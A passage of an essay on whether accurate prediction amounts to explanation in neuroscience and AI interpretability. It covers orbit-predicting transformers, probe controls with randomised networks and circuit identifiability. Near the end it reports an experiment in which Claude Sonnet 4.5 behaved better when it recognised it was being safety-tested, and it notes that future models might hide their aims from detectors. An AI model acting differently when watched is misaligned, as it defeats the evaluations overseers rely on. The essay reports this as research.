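Planetary motion is a cleaner test because its mechanism fits in one short equation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, and its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position. One of the researchers explains in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that success on problems with known answers would justify more trust in such predictions when the answer is unknown.

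To find out whether the network had learned Newton's law, the team fine-tuned it, which means training it a little further on a new task. The task was to state the gravitational force on a planet:

F = G·m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already relied on this law should need few examples to predict the force. The researchers supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system, and the network's predictions for the other points were poor.

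They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its answers. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different laws:

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
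| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Three of these formulas do not contain the distance at all.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so the size of the force on it can't be inferred from its positions, and the test may therefore seem unfair. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. Within one system, only the distance changes. They also ran a control in which a simple model received the true masses and positions, and the same search found Newton's law in all five samples. This shows that the search can work, but the control had an easier task than the transformer, which never saw the masses. When the researchers trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, the search again found a wrong law, with the force proportional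 to m₁/eʳ.

In a similar experiment, Vafa and colleagues took networks that almost always chose legal moves in the board game Othello and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The networks had apparently learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict the next move.

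Serre and Pavlick point out that the true law was simple and had generated all the training data, which is worrying for neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* suggests that a transformer trained on recordings from the motor cortex might likewise predict firing rates well without revealing what the circuit computes.

#### Did the test destroy the evidence?

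Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning erased the physical information it was supposed to detect. They left the transformer's weights unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activity. On unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates from one of the later layers had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe given only the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuned network's activity also carried less information about a planet's speed and its distance from the star.

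Internò and colleagues blame this loss on training data in which every star had the same mass. That could explain the poor results for our own solar system. It explains the five strange laws less well, because Vafa and colleagues describe using stars of widely varying mass in that experiment.

Fine-tuning can also produce the opposite error. Internò's team tested networks that had been trained to predict a simulated supernova but did so rather poorly. A linear probe found almost no information about the explosion's internal energy, but fine-tuning one of the networks raised the correlation to 0.71. Someone who used only fine-tuning would have wrongly concluded that the network had this information beforehand.

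Even a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information it reads, and information about force comes almost free with a good prediction. Force divided by mass is acceleration, and over short intervals acceleration is roughly

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²

Suppose a planet is at positions 10, 12 and 13 along a line at three successive moments. It moved 2 units and then 1, so its acceleration is −1, which is also 13 − (2 × 12) + 10. A linear probe can calculate this weighted sum from any network whose activity contains the three positions, even if the network found the next position by extending a curve.

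In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained networks that show the difference. They first found a flaw in the original design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated random code. After training, the best linear reading of those codes recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, so the network had a poor map of space. They gave their own transformers ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

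They then varied how many past positions a network received. With only two, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. With 100, the R² was 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Kepler's discovery that orbits are ellipses. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately because a long history makes it less sensitive to noise, so choosing between the two on accuracy would have meant picking the one further from Newton's law.

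These results also help to interpret the other reply, in which Internò and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.91 for force. A network that mostly fits ellipses can score higher, since an R² of 0.9 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.95. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but a correlation of 0.91 does not rule out curve-fitting.

Liu and colleagues show that a fairly ordinary transformer can represent gravitational force very precisely, so the original failure was not inevitable. But they limited the network to two positions because they knew that Newton's laws require no more. A neuroscientist studying an unknown circuit would not know which limit to impose.

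### Dead fish and random networks

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, a standard analysis found signals in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. This happened because the analysis ran so many tests. If a scan contains 10,000 voxels and each has a one in a thousand chance of passing the test by luck, about ten will pass. A stricter threshold that accounts for the number of voxels removes almost all such results.

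*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to lack the mechanism. The usual test case is a randomised network, like the untrained GPT2-XL that predicted brain recordings.

The dead salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, but a random network's activity contains a good deal of information about its input. Random weights rarely erase the differences between sentences, so "a wonderful film" and "a terrible film" still produce different activity. A probe may be able to use that activity to tell positive from negative in new sentences. This is not a statistical fluke, but it doesn't show that the network learned to recognise sentiment.

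#### Which probe results survive the comparison?

Three experiments in the same paper compare trained networks with random ones. The first used BERT, an early transformer from Google, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained network could tell positive from negative sentiment much better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The later layers did begin to score higher than the copies, so the result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

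The researchers also trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Probes on the trained BERT did significantly better than probes on the random copies only in the middle layers, and this margin was much smaller than their margin over guessing. A word alone often determines its part of speech (for example, "the" is always an article), and random layers preserve this information.

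In the third experiment, a probe estimated the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activity as it processed their names. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had earlier used such probes to look for signs that language models represent space. This time the researchers randomised the model's layers but kept its trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than this, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance. The model's layers seem to add some geographic information, but most of the information the probe uses is already in the embeddings.

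#### Saliency maps, features and algorithms

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that some saliency methods still produced convincing maps, with the outline of the object clearly visible. Those methods were largely picking out edges in the picture, which an edge detector can do without any classifier. Other methods gave very different maps once the weights were random.

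Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem. Researchers often evaluate the features automatically, by having a language model describe the passages that activate a feature and then testing how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other passages. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, and it can occur in a random network because each word still has its own vector. A feature that responds to the name "Einstein" may therefore appear even if the transformer was never trained. One that also responded to "the physicist who developed relativity" would be much harder to get from random weights, but an average score over many features might not reveal the difference.

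Interventions do not always solve this problem. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and look for a mapping between its variables and the network's activity. They then patch the activity that represents one variable and count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing versions of this method can, in general, find explanations in random networks.

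The trouble comes from mappings that are too flexible. Suppose the proposed algorithm checks whether two numbers are equal. A random network's activity may contain both numbers without any comparison between them. A flexible enough mapping can do the comparison itself, and researchers may then attribute the resulting "equality" variable to the network. Neuroscientists have the same problem with regressions that make different models look alike. Restricting the mapping helps, but researchers then need a reason to think the network represents its variables in the way the restriction allows.

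### Many circuits for one behaviour

A very small network allows a different check, because researchers can test every possible explanation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues did this in 2025 with networks that compute logical functions. They tried both common strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, or proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, both led to many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. Many circuits remained even after the researchers kept only those that reproduced the behaviour with as few parts as possible.

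Two explanations can fit a network's behavior equally well. Suppose a network should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A hidden unit adds the inputs, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2, and the network outputs 1 only when the activity is 1. One explanation is that the network checks whether the total is odd. Another is that it checks whether at least one input is on, but not both. The two explanations predict the same outputs for all four possible inputs, but if someone forced the hidden unit to 3, the first would predict an output of 1 and the second an output of 0.

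An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one under consideration that fits the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two ways this can fail, underspecification and overdetermination.

Underspecification means that the observations don't determine which explanation is right, as with the two accounts of the hidden unit. It mainly affects methods that predict or describe, including probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. For example, if every positive review in a sample contains an exclamation mark and no negative review does, one probe could detect sentiment and another punctuation, and both would be perfectly accurate. The orbit studies had the same problem, since an ellipse and a law of force can both predict where a planet will be. The paper's main remedy is to restrict the possible explanations, for instance by allowing only simple probes. But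 a simple explanation can still be wrong, since detecting punctuation is no more complicated than detecting sentiment.

Overdetermination means that the system contains several pathways, each of which is enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects causal methods, such as ablation and the search for circuits. In the paper's example, an input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. This system has three perfectly faithful circuits: A alone with B set to 0, B alone with A set to 0, and both together.

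Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the circuit with both parts, which is the only complete description, and leaves a tie between A and B. No other general preference can break the tie, because the two parts play identical roles. Testing more inputs cannot break it either, because A and B always agree.

Intervening on one part at a time identifies the correct circuit. If X is 0 and an experimenter forces A to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0, so that circuit is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both parts matches the network in both tests.

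So when Méloux and colleagues found many circuits for one behaviour, it meant that the usual tests could not single out one account, not that there was no fact about how the network worked. The two-part example is easy because the interventions to try are obvious. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only on certain inputs, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions would expose it. Until they find those interventions, they can accurately report only that several circuits fit the evidence.

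## When is accurate prediction enough?

If several circuits fit the evidence and predict the same behaviour, it may not matter which one is right. A paralysed person who wants to move a cursor needs a device that reads their intentions correctly, whether or not anyone can explain how the motor cortex works. Some researchers go further and argue that their fields would learn more by aiming at prediction first.

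### Explanations that fail on new data

Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall made this case in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017). They argued that psychologists' focus on the causes of behaviour had produced intricate theories with little or unknown ability to predict what people will do. Researchers typically fit a model to one sample and report that the result is statistically significant, but they seldom check how well the same model, with the same weights, predicts the behaviour of people outside that sample.

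A model that fits one sample well may still predict poorly for new people. If p predictors are unrelated to the outcome, ordinary regression on n people still gives an average R² of p/(n − 1). Ten irrelevant personality scores from 50 people will therefore "explain" about 20 per cent of the variance in their exam results, on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model's squared error on new people will be about 26 per cent larger, on average, than if the researcher had guessed the sample's mean for everyone. Yarkoni and Westfall see p-hacking as the same mistake, because a researcher who tries different analyses until one gives a significant result is also fitting chance patterns in the sample.

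Many published findings have failed on new data. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015, 36 per cent of the replications gave significant results, compared with 97 per cent of the original studies. The effects were on average about half as large as in the originals.

A true explanation can predict worse than a false one. Suppose that y = x₁ + 0.1x₂ + ε, where x₁ and x₂ are independent causes, ε is noise, and all three have a variance of 1. Leaving out x₂ adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected squared error. Estimating its weight from 50 people adds about 1/50, or 0.02. A researcher with 50 participants will therefore predict better, on average, by leaving out x₂, even though it is a real cause.

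This last example also supports an objection to putting prediction first, since a psychologist who chose models only by their accuracy would conclude that x₂ does nothing. Held-out data usually come from new people in the same population under the same conditions, and the barometer rule for storms would easily pass a test of that kind. The replication failures give researchers a strong reason to test explanations on new data, but little reason to give up on them. Yarkoni and Westfall largely agree, since they expect more attention to prediction to eventually improve our understanding of behaviour.

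### Prostheses and diagnosis

It is easier to argue that accurate prediction is enough when the goal is practical. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) describes brain-machine interfaces that record from electrodes in the motor cortex and use a decoder program to convert this activity into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. Similar devices can decode speech. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a man with motor neurone disease whose speech had become very hard to understand. As he tried to speak, their decoder correctly identified 97.5 per cent of his words, from a vocabulary of 125,000, over more than eight months.

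The decoder worked without anyone knowing how the cortex plans a word. The man could see the words on a screen and tell when they were wrong, and the researchers could refit the decoder as the signals changed. The decoder also only reads from the brain. A device that stimulates the cortex, for instance to restore a sense of touch, depends on how the tissue responds to the current, and recordings made without stimulation may predict that response poorly.

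Diagnosis can likewise rely on a correlate of a disease instead of its cause, but the result can mislead doctors who act on it. Rich Caruana and colleagues described an example in 2015. An earlier project had trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and one of them learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the data because the hospitals tended to send these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have removed the treatment that made the prediction accurate. The project's neural network was more accurate than its logistic regression, but the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients because they couldn't see whether it had learned the same rule.

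Accurate prediction is enough for a prosthesis or a diagnosis as long as the patients, equipment and treatment stay similar to those in the data, and acting on the prediction does not change the relationship it depends on. Someone must also be able to notice errors before they do serious harm. Choosing a treatment requires more, because a doctor needs to know what would happen under each option. A randomised trial can show this without revealing a mechanism. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, though scientists still disagree about how they work.

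Laboratories could use predictions in a similar way to plan experiments. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) reports that Meta's model, trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI scans, predicts brain responses several times as accurately as traditional linear encoding models. A laboratory might test a hundred versions of a stimulus on the model, then scan people with only the five most promising. If the model is wrong, the laboratory wastes some scanner time but can find the error, which it would miss if it published the model's predictions without scanning anyone.

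### A network as a mechanism

All these uses treat the model as a black box. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) make the bolder claim that some deep networks are mechanistic models of the visual system, so their predictions come from parts and organisation like the brain's.

They accept most of Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model correspond to the mechanism's parts and causal relations. But every model leaves things out, so they add two conditions and call the result "3M++". First, the model must be "runnable", meaning it keeps enough of the causal structure to reproduce the phenomenon. A diagram with an arrow from "image" to "recognition" would not meet this condition. Second, researchers must map the model to a brain by the same principles they use to map one animal's brain to another's. Yamins and others later developed this idea into inter-animal transforms.

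In most such networks, each unit follows a rule that neuroscientists already use to describe a visual neuron:

nᵢ = N[Σⱼ aⱼᵢnⱼ + b]

To calculate a cell's firing rate nᵢ, take a weighted sum of the rates nⱼ of its input cells, add a constant b, and apply a simple function N. For example, N might turn negative numbers into zero. Suppose a cell has an excitatory input with a weight of 0.5 and an inhibitory input with a weight of −1, and b is 2. If the excitatory input fires at 10 spikes per second and the inhibitory input at 4, the cell fires at 5 − 4 + 2 = 3 spikes per second. If the inhibitory input rises to 8, the sum is −1, and with this N the cell stops firing.

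Real neurons are more complicated, and Cao and Yamins call the rule provisional. They argue that experimenters make the same simplification whenever they record firing rates and ignore the molecules, so anyone who rejects the networks for this reason must also reject many standard analyses of recordings. If physiologists find a better rule, modellers can build networks from it. The layers of a convolutional network also correspond roughly to the sequence of areas in the ventral stream, and each layer repeats the same local operations across the image, much as the cortex does.

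This is a good answer to the complaint that artificial units are too simple to explain anything, but it is less convincing on whether a particular network has the right organisation. The two circuits that compute the higher of two firing rates are both runnable, and both also meet the second condition if the mapping between animals is linear. Yet silencing one cell would distinguish them. Cao and Yamins could reply that the right mapping may be stricter than a linear one, or that the two circuits are the same mechanism at the level that matters. The second reply would be hard to defend once silencing the cell had shown a difference between them.

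They also require an explanation to be intelligible, so that people can manipulate it in their minds. A companion paper argues that researchers can understand a network through the task it was optimised for, even if they can't interpret its weights. When a network and a brain must both solve a hard problem, few mechanisms will work, so the problem helps to explain why the brain is as it is. How many mechanisms would work is an empirical question. Very different vision networks get similar brain scores, which suggests either that many mechanisms can recognise objects or that the scores can't distinguish between them.

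### Does accuracy cost understanding?

Chirimuuta argues that in some areas of neuroscience, the models that predict best now contribute less to understanding than their simpler predecessors did. Chirimuuta relies on the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can foresee its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. A perfect oracle would fail this test, because scientists could only ask it questions and write down the answers.

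An early model of the motor cortex passes. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues described how a cell's firing rate depends on the direction θ in which a monkey moves its arm:

r = b + k cos(θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the cell's preferred direction. If b is 20 and k is 15, a cell that prefers movements to the right fires 35 times per second for those, 20 for movements straight up and 5 for movements to the left. A reader can use the formula to estimate roughly how fast the cell will fire for a movement up and to the right. Recurrent neural networks can decode movements more accurately than the older linear methods, but the relation they learn is spread over thousands of weights, and nobody can work out its predictions by looking at them.

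Chirimuuta limits the claim to networks that are used because they can approximate almost any function and whose units do not stand for neurons. The claim therefore does not directly contradict Cao and Yamins, whose networks are supposed to represent the brain's organisation. Chirimuuta also concludes that understanding often comes from idealisations that are not literally true, such as the cosine formula. According to BJPS Review of Books' *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta's later book extends this into a general view of neuroscience, that researchers organise their work around simplifications and in an important sense construct the systems they study.

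The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box." The neuroscientist Anthony Zador warned in The Transmitter in April 2026 of "prediction without compression", in which researchers don't distill complex phenomena into simpler principles and end up understanding neither the brain nor the model.

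In their reply, *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Barnaby Crook and Lena Kästner deny any fundamental trade-off. They agree that deep networks are hard to understand, but argue that a model's predictive success does not itself limit how much anyone can learn from it, and that deep learning gives neuroscientists another perspective to combine with their existing methods. In a similar spirit, *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) proposes practical ways to study the brain with language models, though they were not built to explain it. Researchers can perturb the models as they would a laboratory animal, and can "brain-tune" them by training their internal activity to match recordings from people doing a natural task.

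Part of the disagreement is over the word "fundamental". Chirimuuta describes a trend over about 20 years. She follows de Regt in holding that intelligibility depends on scientists' skills and background knowledge, which can improve. A single model that became much simpler without losing accuracy would show that accuracy and intelligibility need not conflict.

#### A model of V4 made 5,000 times smaller

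In work first released in 2023, Benjamin Cowley and colleagues trained a group of deep networks, with about 60 million parameters in total, directly on recordings from macaque V4. Together, these networks predicted V4 responses about 50 per cent more accurately than the usual networks, which are trained on a task such as labelling photographs. The researchers then trained much smaller networks to copy these predictions and pruned the parts that made little difference. The resulting models had about 12,000 parameters each and were just as accurate.

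The researchers also checked the compact models against recordings from the animals. They synthesised images that should make a neuron respond as strongly as possible, and others with small changes that should greatly alter its response. The recordings confirmed that the models had captured the neurons' preferences.

The researchers found that the compact models of different neurons began with similar filters and specialised only at a later stage, where each model combined the filters' outputs in its own way. In the model of one neuron that responds to dots, they could follow the calculation from beginning to end as a series of simple steps.

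The compact models therefore explain how a small network can produce a V4 neuron's preferences, and they give a hypothesis about how the brain might do so. In Craver's terms, they are "how-possibly" models. Nobody has matched the filters to particular cells, and the tests with images covered only the models' outputs, not their internal steps. But the hypothesis is specific enough to check. If V4 neurons draw on a shared set of inputs, silencing some of those inputs should affect many neurons with quite different preferences.

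The result favours Crook and Kästner on the trade-off. Most of the 60 million parameters contributed nothing to accuracy, so their number did not measure how complicated the neurons' responses are. But a network with 12,000 parameters does not meet de Regt's criterion by itself. The dot detector became intelligible only after a separate investigation, and a description of one neuron's calculation does not provide the general principles Zador wants.

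A large model can also help researchers notice a simple pattern that they then confirm without the model. Lowet, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A hippocampal digital Twin reveals latent structure in freely flying bats*, trained a transformer on the bats' flights and on recordings from the hippocampus, a region involved in navigation and memory. The model's internal activity suggested that the hippocampus represents different routes between the same two places similarly, which was not apparent from the bats' physical positions. The team then checked the recorded neurons and found that they fired at corresponding stages of the different routes, in much the same order. This finding describes what the neurons do, and it holds whether or not the transformer works like a hippocampus.

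### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Some philosophers see causal explanation as a kind of prediction. On James Woodward's account, explaining an outcome means saying how it would change if someone intervened on its causes. A barometer reading therefore does not explain a storm, because changing the reading would not change the storm.

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned a version of this idea into a statistical method, invariant prediction, in 2016. Suppose the brightness of a light, X, affects a neuron's firing, Y, and the neuron drives a muscle that contracts by Z:

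Y = X + ε

Z = Y + η

Let X and ε have a variance of 1 and η a variance of 0.1. The muscle then predicts the neuron's firing with an R² of 0.95, and the light with an R² of only 0.5, so anyone who wanted accuracy would choose the muscle. In a second session, an experimenter contracts the muscle at random with an electrode. The contractions no longer predict the neuron's firing, but the firing still rises by 1 for each unit of brightness. In a third session, the experimenter varies the brightness more widely, and this relation still holds.

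The method tests every set of predictors and keeps those for which the same weights and the same spread of errors hold in all sessions. Here only the light passes. The predictors that appear in every set the method keeps are direct causes of the outcome, with a chosen level of confidence. This requires that no intervention acts on the outcome directly and, in the basic version, that no unmeasured factor affects both the outcome and its causes. If the sessions are too similar, many sets pass and the method may identify no causes.

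A doctor choosing a treatment needs this kind of prediction, which excludes everything that merely accompanies the outcome. But it gives little information about the parts of the mechanism. "Direct" means only that no other measured variable comes in between, so the light would count as a direct cause of the firing even though the eye and several relays of cells separate them. If a surgeon replaced the eye with a camera that sent the same signals down the optic nerve, the light would still cause the firing, but through a different mechanism.

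Researchers can close some of this gap by intervening inside the brain, for example with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, fitted recurrent networks to recordings from mice and tested them on perturbations not used in the fitting. Networks with some biological structure, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons with realistic connections, predicted the effects better than generic networks, which did poorly. In this case, modeling the parts more accurately improved the predictions, so even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to care about mechanisms.

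A model that predicted the effect of every possible intervention on every part of a brain would have to represent those parts somehow. Its users might still not understand how the brain works, just as the perfect simulation of the games console's chip doesn't explain the chip to anyone who doesn't already know about logic gates. Understanding a mechanism requires both the information that Woodward says an explanation must contain and the ability to use it, which is de Regt's criterion.

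### The 2026 debate over brain models

Large investments have made the argument more urgent. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that models trained on enough brain data will keep improving, as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or started building such models in 2026. On 11 November, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bingni Brunton and Patrick Mineault on whether models that successfully predict brain activity will also help explain the brain, and whether understanding the brain requires a model of the body. A live session was scheduled for 15 November at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting.

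Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) argue in *The digital sphinx* that animal intelligence emerges from interactions between the nervous system and the body, not purely from abstract computation in the brain. In the subtitle, they ask whether a worm's brain could control a fly's body. If training could make that combination walk convincingly, lifelike walking would be poor evidence that a simulated fly has a fly's wiring.

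Mineault has worked more on models of the senses, and has a mixed view of their record, given how little their predictions of IT have improved. Mineault was also the lead author of *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap that considers both models of sensory systems and digital twins of whole embodied animals.

The case for including the body is strongest for movement. The same command to a muscle moves a leg differently depending on its posture and the ground, and the resulting sensations change what the brain does next. A model trained only on neural recordings might predict this activity without separating what the brain generated from the effects of sensory feedback from the leg. *The embodied brain* (2026) reviews simulations that connect a model nervous system to a model body. Researchers can replay an animal's recorded movements in these simulations to estimate quantities they could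 not measure, and can perturb any part of the simulated system. CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* calls for models of this closed loop between brain and body whose internal dynamics correspond to identifiable biological components. The body seems less important for explaining how a monkey recognises a photograph flashed for a tenth of a second, since the animal has hardly any time to move.

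In October 2026, Konrad Kording, who co-wrote the microprocessor study, published an essay titled *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists*. In philosophy, a quietist declines to take sides in a dispute because they think there is no substantive question to settle. A quietist about brain models would ask which results a network predicts rather than argue over whether it "really" is a mechanism of vision. Kording also says in the essay that a recent analysis of the philosophy of NeuroAI, the field that combines neuroscience and AI, gets things backwards.

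That is good advice when both sides expect the same result from every experiment, but not for the two circuits that compute the higher of two rates, because an experiment could show which one an animal has. Kording's "usually" allows for exceptions, and this should be one. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) instead suggests that neuroscientists may need a new concept of "understanding", because many complex behaviours have resisted mechanistic explanation. However, a looser concept could make it easier to call a good prediction an explanation.

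### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

Some interpretability researchers have also lowered their explanatory ambitions. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that completely reverse-engineering networks was no longer their main goal. They now begin with a practical problem, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first.

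The team had been disappointed by sparse autoencoders, and in March 2025 it reported on an attempt to detect harmful requests from a model's activity. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from their training data. Detectors that used a few autoencoder features did noticeably worse on these unfamiliar requests. Detecting harmful requests requires only accurate prediction, so a probe can be used for this even though it doesn't show how the model processes them.

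Nanda and colleagues also point to an experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often said during safety tests that it was probably being tested. When the researchers suppressed activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggested that its good behaviour in tests might partly depend on recognising that it was being tested, and the researchers could learn this without a complete circuit.

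*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also calls its proposal "pragmatic", but uses the word in a different sense. It proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives. A probe could be very useful without meeting that standard.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in December 2025, citing progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits. Usefulness is a weak standard on its own because researchers can measure it only on failures they have already collected. A probe that catches today's harmful requests may depend on their wording. If a future model hides its aims in a new way, researchers will have no examples with which to train a detector or discover that it doesn't work.

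## Which safeguards keep prediction and explanation apart?

Researchers have proposed several rules to keep accurate predictions and apt descriptions from being mistaken for mechanisms, but most cover only one stage of a study. The rules form a seven-step procedure when put in order.

| Step | Error it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State whether the claim is predictive, descriptive or causal | Testing one claim and announcing another | A less striking headline |
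| 2. Compare with simple baselines and randomised networks | Crediting learning for what the input or the design already supplies | Repeating the analysis, sometimes hundreds of times |
| 3. Name a rival mechanism and test where the two disagree | Counting evidence that fits both | New stimuli or recordings |
| 4. Intervene, and predict the results beforehand | Mistaking a by-product for a cause | Low in a network, high in a brain |
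| 5. State the assumptions and stress at least one | Treating a good score as proof of a mechanism | Experiments that may sink the result |
| 6. Test new conditions, seeds and models | Mistaking a quirk of one sample or network for a general fact | More participants, or retraining |
| 7. Report uncertainty and word the conclusion to match | Presenting one of several explanations as the only one | A weaker-sounding paper |

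A well-known claim about language can show what each step does:

> The brain predicts the next word, because language models that do so predict brain activity.

The claim draws on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and learns from its errors. The 2021 comparison of 43 language models seemed to support the claim, as did two studies of people listening to stories. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues reported in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022) that a word's embedding helped predict brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the listener heard the word. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) found in fMRI scans of 304 people that a language model matched the brain better when they added information about words further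 ahead.

### 1. Say what kind of claim it is

Colaço and colleagues advise researchers to say which features of a model they attribute to the brain. For example, a modeller might claim that the brain processes images in the same sequence of stages as a network, without claiming that the brain learned in the same way.

"The brain predicts the next word" could mean that people learn language by trying to predict words, which is a claim about training. It could also mean that listeners guess each word just before they hear it. Or it could be a description, that activity before a word carries information about the word, whatever produces that activity. Replacing "predicts" with a neutral symbol, as McDermott advised for the names in programs, exposes the ambiguity quickly. The studies of listeners bear mostly on guessing, so the claim becomes:

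> The internal activity of language models predicts brain recordings. A possible cause is that listeners guess each word before they hear it.

### 2. Compare with baselines and randomised networks

A score means little without a simpler system's score to compare it with. In the recordings used in the 2021 comparison, features such as sentence length and word position accounted for most of what GPT2-XL explained.

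Randomised networks provide another comparison, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns it into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and calculates a statistic T for each, such as a probe's accuracy. Then

p = (1 + number of copies whose T is at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies do at least as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or 0.04. The false-positive rate stays at or below the chosen threshold for any number of copies, but having few copies limits how low p can go: with 20, the minimum is 0.048. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT and, to be cautious, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 12 needs at least 239 copies for p to get that low.

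BERT's sentiment probes failed this test in every layer, and its part-of-speech probes passed only in the middle layers. The probes for the location of places passed easily in the final layers, with a z-score of about 25.

A control has to match the claim it tests. Randomly rotating a layer's activity scrambles what each neuron responds to, so it suits claims about single neurons. It is useless for a linear probe, which can read the rotated activity just as well. Many of these controls need no retraining and take at most a single pass through the network.

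Beating a random network is still a weak test. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) used much stricter controls, including language-model features shifted in time and random features that drift as slowly as the real ones. Of 414 comparisons with brain recordings, 196 beat a baseline of nuisance features, but none passed when they also had to beat the best of the stricter controls.

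The standard may be too strict. Some of the controls, such as features computed with the context reversed, still contain information from a language model, so the original features can lose to them and still be informative. Jia also checked whether real brains could pass a related test, which compares patterns of similarity across recording sites. In one dataset, a brain passed on all nine summary measures as a model of itself on another occasion. In another dataset, one person's brain failed on all nine as a model of another person's, so we can learn very little from a language model's failure on that dataset.

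After this step, the claim is about some recordings and not all of them:

In some recordings, trained language models predict brain activity better than simple features or untrained networks do. This may be because listeners guess each word before they hear it.

### 3. Name a rival and find where it disagrees

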